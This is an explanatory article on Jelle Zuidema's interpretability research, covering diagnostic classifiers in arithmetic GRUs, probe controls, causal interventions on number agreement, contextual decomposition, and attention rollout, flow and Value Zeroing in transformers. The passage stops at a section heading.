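# Jelle Zuidema on what makes an interpretation of a neural network trustworthy: from probing to causal and attribution methods

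## Diagnostic classifiers and what decoding can show

Willem (Jelle) Zuidema is an associate professor at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) of the University of Amsterdam, where his lab develops methods for working out how neural networks produce their outputs. He has written nearly all his papers on the subject with students and colleagues, so their claims belong to all the authors.

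Much of this work concerns language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Until about 2018, most of them were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that changes with every word and holds whatever the network retains of the sentence so far. These numbers result from training. Nobody assigns them a meaning, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

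A common test case is number agreement, the match between a subject and its verb in singular or plural. In "the letters from the lawyer were late", the verb has to agree with "letters". The singular noun "lawyer" is an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb, differs from the subject in number, and can mislead a model into predicting "was". A model that gets such sentences right may be tracking the grammatical subject or relying on something cruder that happens to work. Linguists will find the first explanation plausible, meaning that it matches what they expect. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and the output alone rarely shows whether a plausible explanation is also faithful.

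Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, proposed examining the hidden states directly by training a second, very small model, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict some property from them and seeing how well it does. Two other groups published much the same idea at about the same time. Adi and colleagues used the term "auxiliary prediction tasks". Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called their classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. "Probing" became the usual name, as Zuidema's lab acknowledges on its page, ILLC's *Our research*.

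### The arithmetic experiments

Natural language is difficult to test such a tool on because it mixes sentence structure with ambiguity, idiom and irregular forms, so Veldhoen and colleagues used arithmetic. The words in their "sentences" are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets, and the meaning of a sentence is its solution. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) extends the study and appeared in a journal in 2018.

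The network at the centre of both papers is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It has learned gates that set, for each number in the hidden state, how much of the old value stays and how much a new one replaces:

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

Here h_t is the hidden state after word t, h̃_t is a candidate state that depends on the new word and the old state, z_t contains gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs, each with only 15 hidden units, on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, using 3,000 of each length. They tested the networks on expressions with up to nine numbers, which run to 33 words including operators and brackets. Most of the GRUs handled lengths that were not in the training data, and their errors grew slowly with length. They had evidently learned some procedure that takes brackets into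 account.

The authors considered two. The recursive strategy solves each bracketed part separately and parks the unfinished outer result on a stack, a last-in, first-out store, until the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts every number straight into one running total. It needs no stored results, but it does need to keep track of whether the next number counts as plus or minus, a variable the authors call the mode, and of earlier modes to return to when a bracket closes. The two strategies come apart on an expression such as (five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)):

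| Number just read | Recursive: value inside the current brackets | Cumulative: running total | Mode for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 | add |
| two | 2 | 3 | subtract |
| three | −1 | 6 | add |
| seven | 6 | −1 | subtract |
| (end of expression) | −1 | −1 | |

After "three", the recursive strategy requires a stored value of −1, since two minus three is −1. The cumulative strategy requires 6, which is five minus two plus three. The three is added because the second minus falls within the scope of the first, so the signs cancel. Both strategies give −1 as the final answer, so only the intermediate values can be used to distinguish them.

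The authors first tried plotting the network's activity. This had worked well for a different network, built in the shape of the expression's own tree, whose two-dimensional representations let them draw every step of its computation as arrows in a plane. For the GRU, they plotted the activity of all 15 units during an expression. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the mode switched, but the output layer barely used the twelfth, and it was unclear whether the tenth was tracking the scope of a minus. Such plots can suggest what single units might be doing, but they miss anything that several units encode together, and nobody can go through them by hand for thousands of expressions.

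Diagnostic classification starts from a hypothesis about what the network might be computing. The researchers work out the value v_t that should be present after each word if the hypothesis is correct. They freeze the network, run it over many expressions, and fit a linear model to the recorded hidden states so that w · h_t + b comes as close as possible to v_t. To test a rival hypothesis, they fit a separate classifier to its target values and compare the fits. The classifier is linear because it is meant to read out a value already present in the hidden states, without computing that value itself.

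The results clearly favored the cumulative strategy. Across 5,000 nine-number expressions, the cumulative classifier's word-by-word predictions correlated with their targets at 0.95 (Pearson's r, where 1 is a perfect linear match), against 0.52 for the recursive classifier. A classifier for the mode was right 98 to 100% of the time on expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% on expressions of nine.

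The classifier results at the final step are weak evidence about which strategy the GRU uses. Its output layer is linear and computes the answer from the last hidden state, so successful training nearly guarantees that a linear classifier can find the right value there. The two strategies also agree at that step, so even a network that did not use the recursive strategy at all would probably show some correlation with the recursive targets. The useful evidence comes from the earlier steps, where the gap between the two hypotheses is large.

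The fit also fails on right-branching expressions, of the form (a minus (b minus (c minus d))), where all the brackets close at the end. The classifiers did badly on these, and the GRU itself made much larger errors. The 2016 paper described this as consistent with the difficulty of using a large stack, but the later paper called the same pattern inconsistent with the cumulative strategy. The later reading is better, because if every bracket closes after the last number, the strategy never has to return to an earlier mode, so right-branching expressions should be the easy ones. A smaller mismatch was that the decoded values drifted a little with every word, whereas the true running total stays constant and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one. That is fair, but the two opposite readings of the same misfit suggest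 that the hypothesis was less precise than the pseudocode made it seem.

### From "decodable" to "computed"

Diagnostic classification assumes that if a network computes a value, or merely keeps track of it, then it should be possible to extract that value from the hidden states. Hupkes and colleagues also infer the converse, that high accuracy indicates that the information is "indeed computed by the network". This does not follow, because the classifier may have computed the value itself, or the value may be present in the hidden state while nothing later in the network depends on it. The assumption does support the negative conclusion that a network does not track a value if no classifier can extract it, but a linear classifier can only rule out values that the network stores linearly.

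The authors anticipated part of this. They thought diagnosing the GRU's gates would require a more complex classifier, since the network uses the gate values only after a multiplication and a non-linearity. They warned that such a classifier might infer "features that are not actually used by the network", as an artefact of projecting small word vectors into a larger space.

The values for both strategies depend on the same words, so a classifier that could compute anything from a trace of the input should have done well on both. It did not, which is some evidence that the classifier was not computing the values itself. But comparing two hypotheses on one trained network cannot distinguish what the network learned in training from what any network with that architecture would encode. Neither arithmetic paper reports results for the same classifiers on an untrained GRU.

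### Control tasks and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure the problem of overly capable classifiers. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. They also built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random tag. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

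A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have reached its score largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely changed the real score. These results partly support the choice of a linear classifier in the arithmetic study, though 71.2% on random tags is still a lot of memorising. The choice of measure can also reverse a finding. ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

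Selectivity describes the probe, so it does not establish that the network learned the property in training. Alain and Bengio had already found that, in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. Their theoretical discussion helps explain this result. If X is the input, Y one layer and Z the next, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that a layer never adds information about the input. It can only make that information easier or harder for a linear classifier to use, and random layers sometimes make it easier.

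*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test to guard against this problem. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responsive" brain regions using a standard analysis. The test runs the same probe on B copies of the network with randomised weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B plus one, so with 100 copies it cannot fall below about 0.01.

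The results vary with the property. For the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, a language model from 2018, every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and can still be decoded after they pass through random layers. For the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160m, a small model, a linear probe could explain about 45% of the variance from the word vectors alone. Random layers reduced that to about 38%, while the trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end far better.

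A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found a starker result when they probed a network that assembles drug-like molecules. Their probes decoded every physicochemical property they tested essentially as well from a randomly initialised copy as from the trained network, and the two probe scores for drug-likeness differed by no more than 0.005. They concluded that the probes were detecting the network's architecture and the way it encodes atoms, and that high probe scores were not evidence that the network had learned chemistry.

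The arithmetic GRU would probably fare better than the sentiment probes. The running total depends on the scope of every minus so far, so no simple sum over the words contains it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names a target that probes cannot decode linearly from the words as a useful contrast. An untrained GRU with 15 units would likely do poorly. This is a guess, but testing it would take little compute.

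### Information that sits idle

Even a simple probe that fails on an untrained network can pick up information that the trained network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects. Subject number never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for subject number on ordinary sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same network was trained on an equally large sample in which number did vary, the probe was right 79.5% of the time.

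Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related comparison on the full training set, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered the same type of network's score from 76.5% to 67.7%, still well above chance. So networks pick up subject number as a by-product, and finding it in a language model does not show that the model uses it to predict a verb.

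Later studies have compared probe results with the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's internal values. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects. They copied hidden states from the processing of one image into the processing of another and checked whether the count changed. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the parts of the image containing objects more than 90% of the time, yet swapping those states had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but a swap could turn a count of one into a count of two. The experiment covered only one small model and 20 image pairs, but it challenges both halves of the original inference, since here neither a high nor a low probe score showed whether a state affected the answer.

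The evidence from language models is less clear-cut. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B and split the model's hidden states into thousands of component features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, while removing features aligned only with the probe changed 6% and removing random ones changed 1%. Over five repeats the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%, so the probe-only features had some effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a recurrent network that solves Sudokus and mazes. Linear probes could decode many of the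 task's variables, but removing the directions they had found showed that those directions had no special causal role.

One could push the arithmetic GRU's hidden state along the direction the classifier found, so that the decoded running total goes from 6 to 8, then let the network read the rest of the expression and see whether its answer changes by 2. Hupkes and colleagues did not try this. Zuidema's group turned to interventions in 2018, the year the journal version came out, when Giulianelli, Harding, Mohnert and colleagues applied diagnostic classifiers to number agreement in a language model in *Under the Hood*.

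## Testing what a network uses by intervention and decomposition

*Under the Hood* uses a language model that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text for an earlier study. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a hidden state and a memory cell from word to word. Learned gates control what enters the cell, what stays there and what passes on to the hidden state. The model has two layers of 650 units each.

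Gulordava and colleagues had also built a difficult test of number agreement. It has 41 English sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, plus nine nonsense versions of each, which substitute random words of the same grammatical type so that meaning doesn't help. The model passed, by giving the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, on 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

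### Where the model keeps number

Giulianelli and colleagues trained ten probes, one for each hidden state, memory cell and gate in the model's two layers, to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the model chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one. For the second layer's memory cell, accuracy was 0.91 on the sentences the model got right and 0.65 on those it got wrong (guessing gives 0.5). For the first layer's cell, it was 0.76 and 0.58. This is better evidence than a single high score, because the probe tends to fail where the model fails. But it is still a correlation, and a confusing sentence could mislead the probe and the model for separate reasons.

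They also trained a separate probe for each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others, a method borrowed from neuroscience. A probe should work at any position where the network encodes number in the same way. Probes from the subject and the verb transferred poorly, while probes from the words in between transferred well to each other. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the LSTM has a short-lived "surface" encoding around the subject and a more stable "deep" one for the words that follow.

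On the sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. The authors took this to mean that the information was gone, but a score below chance suggests instead that the states now indicated the attractor's number. Either way, part of the problem seemed to start at the subject, so the authors intervened there.

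### Nudging the hidden state

The intervention uses the probes in reverse:

1. Let the model read up to the subject, then stop it.
2. Apply the probes to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers to predict the number of the verb.
3. Compute the error between this prediction and the correct number.
4. Find the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, and shift the activations a small step (0.5 times the gradient) in the direction that reduces the error.
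5. Let the model read the rest of the sentence and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

For a linear probe with a logistic output and the usual loss, step 4 amounts to

a′ = a − 0.5 (p − y) w

where a is the activation vector, p is the predicted probability of a plural verb, y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and w contains the probe's weights. The edit always runs along w, and it is larger when the probe is more wrong.

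Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited model gave the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). The edit lowered the log probability of "suggest" to −6.44 and barely changed that of "suggests". Probes at later words also identified the correct grammatical number more often, even from the gates, which the edit had not directly changed. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed.

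Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can "pick up features that are actually used by the LSTM". On ILLC's page, Zuidema's lab now describes the work as a way to check whether probing results reflect the underlying mechanisms. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of causal methods in the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) count the work among the "first hints" of the current wave.

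On the 41 original sentences, the rise from 78.1% to 85.4% means only three more correct answers. The gain of 18 correct answers on the 369 nonsense sentences is more convincing, although these are variants of the same 41. The authors also chose the step size empirically. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns about this kind of evidence because studies usually report an intervention's effect as a single estimate, which makes it hard to tell whether the effect is stable or depends on the sample and the evaluation choices.

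The researchers also take the correct label from outside the model and push the state towards it, so the gain does not show that the model had the right number somewhere and failed to use it. It does show that pushing the state along w after the subject can change the verb several words later, which would not happen if the rest of the network ignored that direction.

The paper reports no control edit of the same size in a random direction, and no edit towards the wrong number. I would not expect a random edit to raise accuracy, since it would not systematically favour the correct verb, so the lack of a random control does not invalidate the result.

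The larger gap is that a successful edit doesn't show that the network reads number from w itself, or that w carries only number. Moving a state along w also moves it along every direction that overlaps with w, so the edit could work even if the network reads number from a somewhat different direction.

Discussing later methods, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may cause more "collateral damage" to the rest of the representation, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the target property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores edits on completeness (how fully they change the target property) and selectivity (how little they change other properties). An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, so the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The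 2018 study checked for side effects only through perplexity, which would probably miss a change confined to a few properties.

The 2018 edit strengthened the correct number and removed nothing. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, a doctoral thesis that Zuidema supervised, nevertheless lists the study among procedures that erase a concept to see whether predictions depend on it. Erasing number would instead test whether the model can manage without it.

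### Splitting a prediction into parts

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) made a more practical criticism of the agreement study, which two of them had co-written. Probing tests one hypothesis about one linguistic pattern at a time, and every step takes training, work and computation. They turned to contextual decomposition (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018), which needs no extra training and works during an ordinary run of the network.

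The researcher picks a phrase, such as the subject, and splits every hidden state into an inside part β, which stems from the phrase, and an outside part γ, which does not. Because the output layer is linear, the scores for the next word split in the same way:

z = Dβ + Dγ + b

Here D is the output layer's weight matrix and b contains its intercepts, the constants that a network adds regardless of the input. Dβ is the phrase's contribution to each possible next word.

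The gates make this difficult, because they add several terms and then squash the sum with a non-linear function. Contextual decomposition divides the result using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The rule adds the terms one by one in every possible order, records how much each changes the result, and averages. Suppose a unit computes tanh(1 + 2), about 0.995, where the 1 is an intercept and the 2 comes from a word. If the intercept is added first, it gets tanh(1), about 0.76, and the word gets the remaining 0.23. If the word is added first, it gets 0.96 and the intercept gets 0.03. Averaging gives the intercept 0.40 and the word 0.60.

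The LSTM updates its memory cell by multiplying gates with contents, and multiplying out the inside, outside and intercept terms gives 15 products. Murdoch and colleagues counted only the five products without an outside term as inside. Jumelet and colleagues let the researcher choose which products count as inside, hence the name generalised contextual decomposition. Their main setting also counts information from the phrase that passes through a gate controlled by other words. In number agreement, the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between help determine when the verb is due, and the original rule would discard that interaction.

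### Singular and masculine as defaults

To see how much of a prediction stems from the subject, Jumelet and colleagues discarded everything outside the subject's contribution and checked which verb form still scored higher. They called this pruning. If the model relies on the subject, pruning should remove distractions and raise accuracy. They used the same LSTM and sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", with these results (accuracy in %):

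| Subject, attractor or other noun | Full model | Subject alone | Intercepts alone | Subject without intercept interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

With a plural subject and a singular attractor, the subject's contribution alone gives the right verb every time, and the intercepts alone never do. With singular subjects, the intercepts alone are almost always right. Both results for the intercepts occur because their contribution favours a singular verb nearly regardless of the sentence. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts a singular verb unless the subject supplies enough evidence for a plural one.

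The singular default does not follow the frequencies in the training text, where the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms. Infinitives may explain some of that difference, since "greet" is both a plural form and an infinitive. The output layer's intercepts also favour the plural forms on average, so the singular default comes from inside the LSTM.

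The gender test compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after "because" in sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". With two unambiguously female nouns, the model favoured "he" in only 1.2% of sentences. With two stereotypically female occupations, it favoured "he" in 84.6%. The intercepts alone favoured "he" in every sentence. Part of this is due to word frequency, since "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. The output layer's intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which by itself makes "he" about five times as probable. But even without the output layer's intercepts, the LSTM's own intercepts favoured "he" in 92 to 98% of the sentences with unambiguous nouns.

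*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch version of BERT, found that male defaults can override even explicit cues such as female pronouns. In the LSTM, explicitly female nouns usually overrode the male default when no male noun competed with them.

### A decomposition depends on its conventions

Murdoch and colleagues always put the intercept first when computing Shapley values because this seemed to work better. In the example above, that would raise the intercept's share from 0.40 to 0.76 without changing the network or its output. Jumelet and colleagues discovered how much the order mattered only after peer review. They then switched to averaging over all orders and published both sets of results.

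The differences are largest in the test that excludes interactions with the intercepts. For sentences with two singular nouns, accuracy is 14.8% with the intercept first and 72.7% with all orders. Also leaving out the output layer's intercepts, which favour plural verbs, raises the second figure to 88.7%. The authors write that their conclusions did not change qualitatively, and singular verbs depend more on the intercepts than plural ones under both conventions. But how strong the default appears depends on these choices. At 14.8%, the singular subject seems to contribute almost nothing of its own, while at 88.7% it contributes a good deal.

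All these splits add up to the same output, so we cannot tell from the network's behaviour which is correct. Averaging over orders treats the terms evenly, which is a good reason to prefer it, but this evenness is a property of the rule for dividing credit, not of the network. Pruning also differs from an intervention, because it recalculates the output from one part of a completed run instead of changing the network's state and letting it continue. The paper's claim of a "strong causal relation" between plural subjects and verbs depends on the decomposition having divided the credit correctly.

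### Swapping activations between inputs

Later work from Zuidema's group takes replacement values from another run of the same network, so researchers need not construct an edit from a probe. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) combines this method with probing. The researchers studied Wav2Vec2, a speech recognition model, on phrases in which a sound changes because of the next one. English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because their lips are already closing for the p, but listeners still hear "clean".

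Wav2Vec2 is a transformer, a network whose attention heads move information between positions and whose feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Pouw and colleagues trained probes on ordinary speech to tell n from m at each of the model's 12 transformer layers. When the model correctly wrote "clean", the probes classified the sound as m in the earlier layers and as n in the last ones. When it wrote "cleam", they classified the sound as m throughout. The probes showed roughly where the change from m to n takes place, but not what causes it.

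For that, the authors used pairs of phrases such as "thi[m] packet", which the model transcribed as "thin packet", and "thi[m] leaflet", which it transcribed as "thim leaflet". They ran the model on the second phrase while replacing the output of one component at a time with its output from the first. Replacing feed-forward outputs in layers 1 to 5 at the l sound could turn "thim" into "thin". Replacing them across the whole word "leaflet" was no more effective. In later layers, replacements worked only at "thi[m]", which suggests that the information about the next sound had already moved there.

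This is better controlled than the 2018 edit, since the comparison between positions shows where a replacement fails as well as where it works. However, the paper gives detailed results for only one word pair. The feed-forward pattern held in several other pairs, but the important attention heads varied. Both phrases contain "thi[m]", so the swap cannot show how much the model relies on "thim" not being a word. The paper's behavioural tests suggest that it does rely on this to some extent, because the model restored the intended sound much less often when the altered form was a real word, such as "rum" for "run".

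In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched for the most important of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads without using probes. The model tends to predict "she" after sentences such as "The nurse said that", so they replaced the outputs of heads on these sentences with those from "The man said that". They used three causal methods: one that tests heads individually, one that removes connections from the network, and one that learns which heads to replace. Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three.

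They then retrained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and compared this with retraining ten random heads. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyped sentences, retraining the selected heads improved the bias score by 3.5 to 4.8%, while retraining random heads made it 0.2% worse. On WinoBias, which links pronouns to occupations, the selected heads gave an improvement of 0.9 to 1.4%, less than the 1.9% from random heads. The comparison with random heads therefore supports the choice of heads on CrowS-Pairs but undermines it on WinoBias. The authors suspect that the tests measure different forms of bias, and they caution that causal methods are "not foolproof". The heads they found were mostly in late layers, whereas an earlier study using other sentences had identified heads in the middle layers.

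### What an intervention supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational claims are about what occurs together, interventional claims are about the average effect of a change, and counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

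They call a direction that reliably shifts a model's output a "control handle". Claiming that the model represents a concept along that direction also requires evidence that the effect carries over to other data and is specific to the concept. The 2018 study has some evidence that the effect carries over, since its probes came from Wikipedia sentences with a fixed layout and the edits still helped on nonsense sentences, but it has little evidence that the effect is specific. Saying that the model "actually used" the probe's direction is therefore reasonable if it means that the direction can affect the verb, but too strong if it means that the unedited model depends on it.

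In 2025, Nanda and colleagues set out a pragmatic view that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would fail on them. Chintam and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, since the same attention heads helped on one bias test but barely on another.

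Joshi and colleagues also stress that intervening on a component can be sufficient to change an output even if the component is not necessary for it, because the network may have other routes to the same answer. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that requires assumptions about what stays fixed. For a frozen network, such a claim is easier to test than it sounds, since one can run the same sentence with and without a component and compare the results. The hard parts are choosing what to put in the component's place and generalising to sentences one has not run.

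Default reasoning in number agreement is an example of that difficulty. If one erased number from the LSTM's state after the subject, the model would probably fall back on singular verbs. It would then get the verb wrong after plural subjects but mostly right after singular ones, so number information could look unnecessary for singular subjects even if the intact model had been using it.

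## Tracing how transformers combine words

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or part of one) and updates every vector in each layer. During these updates, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, a process known as context mixing. Knowing which words contributed to the vector that produced a prediction would help explain it, and the attention weights the model already computes seem to provide this information.

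Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. The match between token i's query and token j's key determines the attention weight α_ij, and the head's output for token i is a weighted sum of the values:

z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The weights for each token are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of importance. A residual connection then adds the token's old vector back in, and a feed-forward block transforms the result.

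Plots of attention weights are popular because they take almost no extra work, but they can mislead. A token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is close to zero. The weights also apply to positions rather than words. In the first layer, the position of "key" holds only that word, but a few layers up it also holds information from other words. A high weight on that position is then weak evidence about which word the information came from.

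### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input words. Both start from a graph that connects each position to all positions in the layer below. If W is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, and V contains the vectors entering the layer, then attention plus the residual connection gives V + WV = (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Rescaling so that each row adds up to 1 gives

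A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes along one connection. It multiplies the proportions along each path from a position down to an input word and adds up the products, which is the same as multiplying the matrices of all the layers.

Take two tokens and two layers. In layer 1, the first token's attention weights are (0.9, 0.1) and the second's are (0.6, 0.4). In layer 2, they are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Averaging with the identity matrix turns the layer 1 rows into (0.95, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.7), and the layer 2 rows into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.9). The second token's total weight on the first word is then

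0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365

Raw attention in layer 2 gives 0.2. Most of the rollout figure (0.27) comes through the second token's own position, which already contained some information from the first word after layer 1.

Attention flow treats the same entries as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the most that can flow from a position to an input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection, so in the example the flow is min(0.1, 0.95) + min(0.9, 0.3) = 0.4. The flow to the second word is 0.75. The two flows add up to more than 1 because the algorithm maximises each separately. In larger networks paths share connections, so one cannot simply add up what each path can carry. Computing the flow then requires a maximum-flow algorithm, whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

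### Comparing the scores with blank-out

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. Its classifier reads the final vector of a special token added to the input, so they asked how much each word contributed to that vector.

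As a yardstick they used blank-out scores. They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word symbol and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer dropped. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of scores and ignores their size. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The averages over 2,000 sentences were:

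| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, both methods do far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where positions still correspond to words, does about as well as rollout in the final layer. So on this task, rollout mainly helps people who would otherwise have used raw attention from the upper layers.

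The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is also odd, because rollout differs from raw attention there only by the added identity matrix. That step halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the special token's weight on itself. The other tokens stay in the same order relative to each other, so the whole drop must come from the special token moving up the ranking. These correlations therefore depend a good deal on how a method treats one token.

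The second comparison was with the input gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector. The final-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On 100 sentences from a sentiment task, with a compressed version of BERT, they were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout and flow as slightly better there, but all three are close to useless by this measure. They also caution that the two methods make "many simplifying assumptions" and would be biased towards the first words in models where each word can draw only on earlier ones.

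Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that the evaluation lacked a benchmark independent of the model and compared the methods only with raw attention. They added that rollout gives the same explanation whichever answer one asks about, and cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. In their tests on an image classifier, the overlap between the area a method highlighted and the annotated outline of the object was 46% for raw attention, 55% for rollout and 62% for their own method, which combines attention with gradients and relevance scores.

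So rollout also beat raw attention on a benchmark chosen by other researchers. However, comparing an explanation with an outline that is independent of the model measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and get a poor score. Blank-out scores depend on the model, as any measure of faithfulness must. I think the lack of a comparison with other attribution methods is the more serious gap.

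### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, called it an "unjustified assumption" that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had made the same criticism. In the two-token example, the second token's weight on the first word is 0.365 under this assumption, but it would be 0.66 with no residual connection and 0.15 if attention supplied only a fifth of each new vector.

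Value Zeroing avoids having to choose a proportion, because it measures the effect of a token directly:

1. Run one layer as usual and record its output vector for token i.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head and leave everything else alone.
3. Recompute the layer's output for token i.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs, which measures how far the vector's direction has changed.
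5. Repeat for every j, and rescale token i's scores so that they add up to 1.

When only token j's value is set to zero, token i attends to every token as before but receives nothing from j. Deleting j from the layer's input would also change its key, and since attention weights have to add up to 1, the weights on the other tokens would shift. The score would then combine the loss of j's content with a redistribution of attention that did not happen in the original run. The comparison also includes the feed-forward block, which rollout ignores.

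Like the activation swaps in speech models, this is an intervention. But it measures the effect on another vector in the same layer, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on that vector.

### Three tests

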